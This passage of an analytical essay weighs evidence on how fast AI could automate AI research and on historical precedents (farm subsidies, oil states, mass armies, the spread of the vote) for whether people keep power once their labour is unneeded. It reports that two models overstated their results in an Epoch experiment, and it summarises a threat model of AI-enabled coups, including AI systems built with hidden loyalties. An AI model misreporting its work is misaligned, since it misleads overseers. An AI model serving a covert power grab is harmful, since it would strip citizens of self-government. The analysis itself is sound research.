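Inventing new methods has proved harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew about the method. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test without internet access. No model produced a fundamentally new method, though some were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

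### Mathematics as a precedent

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will soon advance in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it quickly went from school competitions to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030 he expects it to match the best experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

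His argument depends on computers being able to check answers in AI research as they can check proofs in mathematics, because training works best when answers can be checked this way. Security flaws in software can also be checked, since a tester can see whether an attack works. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that reports of such flaws accelerated sharply in 2026, but warns that the data are hard to interpret. Most of the extra reports on two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, credit AI, but elsewhere AI accounts for only a small share of the rise, and the most serious flaws increased less.

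AI research is only partly like this. Researchers can measure whether a training method works, but each attempt uses expensive hardware and gives noisy results, while a failed proof costs very little. Agents' results at OpenAI were also very uneven, as expected if some research tasks are much more like mathematics than others. Patel himself accepts that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

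Patel's precedent is evidence against Erdil's slower forecast of an intelligence explosion. It is much weaker evidence against Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation, because that also requires machines to do physical work, and we can't infer from mathematics how quickly robots will improve.

Repeating Epoch's experiment would help decide between these precedents. If models that had never seen a new training method went from achieving 15 percent of its gain to nearly all of it within a year, mathematics would be the better precedent for AI research. If they stayed near 15 percent while their scores on delegated tasks kept rising, Thorstad's history of research would be the better one.

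## Past cases used to forecast who holds power

Forecasters disagree about what people who don't own AI could demand of those who do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people are safer than horses because they can own capital, vote and revolt. All three powers have so far depended partly on people's work. Most people buy any capital they own with their wages, many gained the vote when governments needed them as workers or soldiers, and a strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers.

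### What displaced workers kept

Horses had no say at all, even over how many of them their owners bred.

Typists and telephone operators could vote, but they had little power as a group. In April 1919 thousands of operators in New England went on strike, stopping telephone service across most of the region, and won a raise within a week. When telephone workers struck nationwide in 1947, dial exchanges kept local calls going in many cities, and the strike largely failed. By then, the young women who would once have become operators were working in offices and restaurants, where they had much less in common to organize around.

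Farmers did far better. American farm subsidies began in 1933, when about a fifth of workers farmed, and have continued even though most of those jobs are gone. Direct payments reached about $46 billion in 2020, a record because of pandemic relief, or roughly $20,000 for every person working on a farm. The European Union spends about a third of its common budget on agriculture, which employs about 4 percent of its workers.

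Rural voters also kept seats that their share of the population no longer justified. In the early 1960s Alabama still elected its legislature from districts based on the 1900 census, so a quarter of the population could choose most of the state senate. The legislators who could have redrawn the districts owed their seats to the old boundaries, and the arrangement lasted until the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 1964.

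This is the most hopeful of the three precedents, but the people who kept their power were mostly landowners. Many Black sharecroppers in Alabama's cotton counties could not vote, and they got little help when machines replaced them. Farm support also costs little, because few people receive it and everyone else pays. The record payments of 2020 were only about 0.2 percent of American output. If most people lost their work, few workers would remain to support them, and the money would have to come from whoever owned the machines.

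### Who would own the machines

Owning capital does not legally depend on having a job. A retired teacher's shares pay the same dividend whether or not anyone still hires teachers, but few people own enough capital to live on.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In America, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for holdings of shares in public companies. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would come from capital, so incomes would become about as unequal as wealth. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

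Trammell and Patel expect the American figure to go beyond 0.75. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation. The AI startups that would gain the most value belong largely to founders and wealthy private investors.

They also expect the gap to keep growing. In the past, extra saving by the rich lowered returns on capital and raised wages, which limited the gap. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit, so families that save more, or have access to better investments, would pull further ahead with each generation.

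Voters could in principle undo much of this. Suppose the poorer half of a country owns 5 percent of its capital, in line with Piketty's finding, and all income comes from capital at the same rate of return. That half then receives 5 percent of income. If the government takes 40 percent of everyone's income and shares it out equally, the poorer half keeps 3 percent of total income and receives another 20 percent, for a total of 23 percent.

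Trammell and Patel think a high, progressive tax on capital would be easier to defend than present taxes, because nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work hard. It would be harder to collect, though, because robot factories need no skilled workforce nearby and can go almost anywhere. An investor with equal stakes in two countries might reinvest all earnings in the one with lower taxes. The investor would have twice as much capital there as in the other country after eight to ten years at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on the tax, but have only a tenuous hope that they will.

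In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complains that Trammell and Patel's essay mixes several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. The first question matters most. Trammell and Patel accept that workers' share of income could even rise if some important goods still needed human labor.

### States that live on oil

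People who doubt that the vote would protect anyone often point to countries that depend on oil revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine built *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, on this comparison. They argue that governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and that a government funded by oil lacks this incentive. A government funded by AI would lack it too. AI could be worse than oil, because it does not run out and could replace the soldiers and officials whom oil-rich rulers still need.

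In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the political part of this claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic, even after he controlled for factors such as income and religion, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

Ross found some support for each of three explanations of how oil hinders democracy. Oil-rich governments can tax lightly and hand out favors, so citizens demand less of them. These governments can also spend more on internal security. Finally, growth based on oil does not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy. Specialists disagree about the role of taxes. The political scientist John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation had ever led people in the Middle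 East to demand that governments account for how they spent the money.

Oil-rich countries also differ from others in ways that a comparison between countries can miss. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore used records going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any trait that doesn't change over time. They found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic.

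Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that oil began to hold back democracy only around the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also suggest that the curse may exist only in certain periods or places. They note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

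If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of oil depends on who gets the money. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a related point about AI. The economist Hazem Beblawi set three conditions for a rentier state, the technical name for a country of this kind, and a country whose government taxed private AI companies would not meet all of them.

| Condition for a rentier state | Government taxes private AI companies | Government owns the AI |
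|---|---|---|
| Foreigners pay most of the money | Only in a country that exports AI services | Only in a country that exports AI services |
| The money goes straight to the state | No, owners receive it first | Yes |
| Few citizens help to earn it | Yes | Yes |

Goldstein and Salib argue that a government taxing private companies would still depend on citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or shut down production. This is a good reason to treat government-owned AI as the closer match to oil. But if a handful of people owned the companies, the government would depend only on them. Ross's result for farm exports doesn't settle which condition matters, because farming, unlike oil, both employs many people and sends most of the money to private owners.

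*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) concludes from later studies that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is the effect researchers have established best. AI forecasters also need evidence about whether democracies collapse, because Drago and Laine worry about democracies too. Hardly any democracies have depended on oil. Of the 16 states most reliant on fuel exports in Ross's 2001 list, only Norway and Venezuela were democracies in the mid-1990s. Norway still is, but Venezuela's democracy collapsed over the next two decades. That gives a base rate of collapse of one in two, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 9 to 91 percent.

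In 2019, the economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway fits this pattern. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per resident. However, a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference.

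Alaska's oil dividend shows that voters can claim a share of such income, but they may not be able to keep it. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The US federal government is also funded mainly by taxes on working people, so the dividend is weak evidence about a country where nobody's work is worth taxing.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the example of oil states to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but this is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oil-rich rulers have sometimes spent heavily on their people, and the argument for acting early has to allow for that.

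Drago and Laine propose a useful warning sign, the makeup of government revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

### Votes for workers and soldiers

Another group of precedents concerns how ordinary people got the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this as a bargain between a rich elite and a poor majority. The rich would rather share some of their income than face a revolution, but the poor can threaten one only from time to time. The poor know the rich can stop sharing once the threat passes, so they may revolt while they have the chance. Extending the vote solves this problem because it lets the poor set taxes even when they can't threaten a revolution, and the rich cannot easily take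 the vote back.

For example, suppose the poor value a payment next year at 90 percent of the same payment now. One unit a year forever is then worth 10 units today, 9 of which come from future years. A revolt would give the poor 6 units a year, after allowing for the damage and the risk of failure, so it is worth 60. The rich can pay 10 units in any year, but will only do so when a revolt is possible. The table shows what their promise to pay is worth to the poor in a year when a revolt is possible, depending on how often such years occur.

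| How often a revolt is possible | Value of the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One year in four | 10 + 9 × 2.5 = 32.5 | The poor revolt unless they get the vote |
| Three years in four | 10 + 9 × 7.5 = 77.5 | The poor accept the promise and do not get the vote |
| Never | 0 | The poor get neither money nor the vote |

In the first row, a vote that brought the poor 7 units every year would be worth 70, so they would accept it instead of revolting. Oddly, they do not get the vote in the second row, because the threat of revolt is so frequent that the rich keep their promise.

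If AI gave the police the means to stop any revolt, a country without elections would move to the bottom row. In a democracy, the poor would already have the vote, and the rich would need a coup to take it away. In the example the vote costs the rich 70 units, so they would gain from any coup that cost them less. Greater inequality makes a coup more tempting, since the poor would vote for higher taxes. The growing concentration of capital that Trammell and Patel expect therefore also matters for the survival of democracy.

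*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for taxes, labor and military service. If governments extended schooling and political rights for these reasons, they might let both decline once machines could do the work and the fighting.

The end of the mass army is a partial test of whether people lose political power when governments need them less. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railroads made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. Governments came to need far fewer soldiers, but they did not take the vote away. The United States lowered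 its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for the Vietnam War. It ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds can still vote.

High taxes on the rich lasted less well. Scheve and Stasavage argue in a separate book that governments taxed the rich so heavily in the twentieth century mainly because mass armies required sacrifices from everyone else. Top rates have since fallen a long way. So people may keep the vote after governments stop needing them as soldiers, but get less money through it.

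The need for workers and soldiers does not explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although the government did not need them as soldiers and had no reason to fear that they would start a revolution. Counting the countries that fit the theory also exaggerates the evidence for it. Many of them industrialized, built mass armies and extended the vote within about a century, while watching their neighbors do the same, so they are closer to one case than to dozens.

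Democracy was rare before industrialization, which somewhat supports the idea that it depends on industrial conditions. Several Greek city-states governed themselves for a couple of centuries, but such small democracies tended to disappear as they expanded or as larger states took control of them. Modern democracies have lasted through large changes in work and war, but none has faced a time when most people's labor was worthless.

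### Gradual disempowerment and the replies

Kulveit and colleagues, who do not expect a coup or a revolt by AI systems, argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, buy and take part. As machines replaced people in each role, governments and companies would have less reason to give people what they want, and elections might continue without deciding much.

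Redistribution would not fully solve this. If the government took money from AI companies and paid it out to citizens, people would no longer starve, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because politics alone would have to provide the protection that people once got from being useful.

Goldstein and Salib reply that politics is stronger than this account allows. If most voters lost their work, most would want redistribution to avoid starving. If people received enough of the income, they would remain the economy's main customers, and companies would keep making what they want. A leader who needs a majority to stay in office also has good reason to pay that majority. On this argument, a single private company that owned all the AI would be in a weak position, because its owners would have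 very few votes to stop others from taking their great wealth.

This reply works as long as elections still decide who governs and officials still carry out the result. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics could go very differently if the government owned one dominant AI system, or if AI systems owned themselves. A company that owned all the AI might also be much harder to tax than its owners' share of the vote suggests, since the tax office, the courts and the army might all depend on its product. The US government bought oil products from Standard Oil, which it broke up in 1911, but did not rely on the company to make decisions.

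*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, pointing out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because people would have years to notice the change and vote against it while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to resist such votes, as tobacco companies did for decades.

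### Revolt when machines can guard the state

A revolt can succeed partly because soldiers and police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check on rulers, since machines could take over much of the security forces' work and predict unrest before it spreads.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, takes this concern further. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and AI could replace them. A head of state might commission AI systems that obey only one person, a developer might build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys, or a small group might gain sole access to the strongest models. The researchers' argument requires machines to replace people only in the army and a few government offices, not across the economy, so the danger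 could come long before mass unemployment.

Oil states offer some evidence on whether money alone can prevent revolt. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, found that oil seems to suppress major nonviolent protest only where oil wealth is relatively high. The threat of revolt has also changed how rulers spend. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor when their long-serving rulers took power in the 1970s. Both later had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat to their survival, as Oman's did. A ruler with machines that could defeat any rebellion would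 lose that motive.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could still keep some power, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. New weapons, such as engineered viruses, might give more people that ability. They hope societies could find a safe version of this, in which citizens have enough power to earn a say in the laws but not enough to cause a catastrophe. Goldstein and Salib likewise suggest that leaders may have more to fear from citizens in the future than they do now.

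This is a weak basis for optimism. A government that feared its citizens could build viruses might share its wealth with them, but it would also have a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and AI would make such surveillance much cheaper. Oman's example does not show which a government would choose, because the sultan could not have watched every Omani.

Voting rights have survived for about fifty years since the end of mass armies, which is the best evidence that they could also survive the end of the need for workers. But throughout that period people still staffed the armies, police forces and courts, and could refuse to help a leader who ignored an election. No past case shows what happens to voting rights when a leader doesn't need people to do those jobs.
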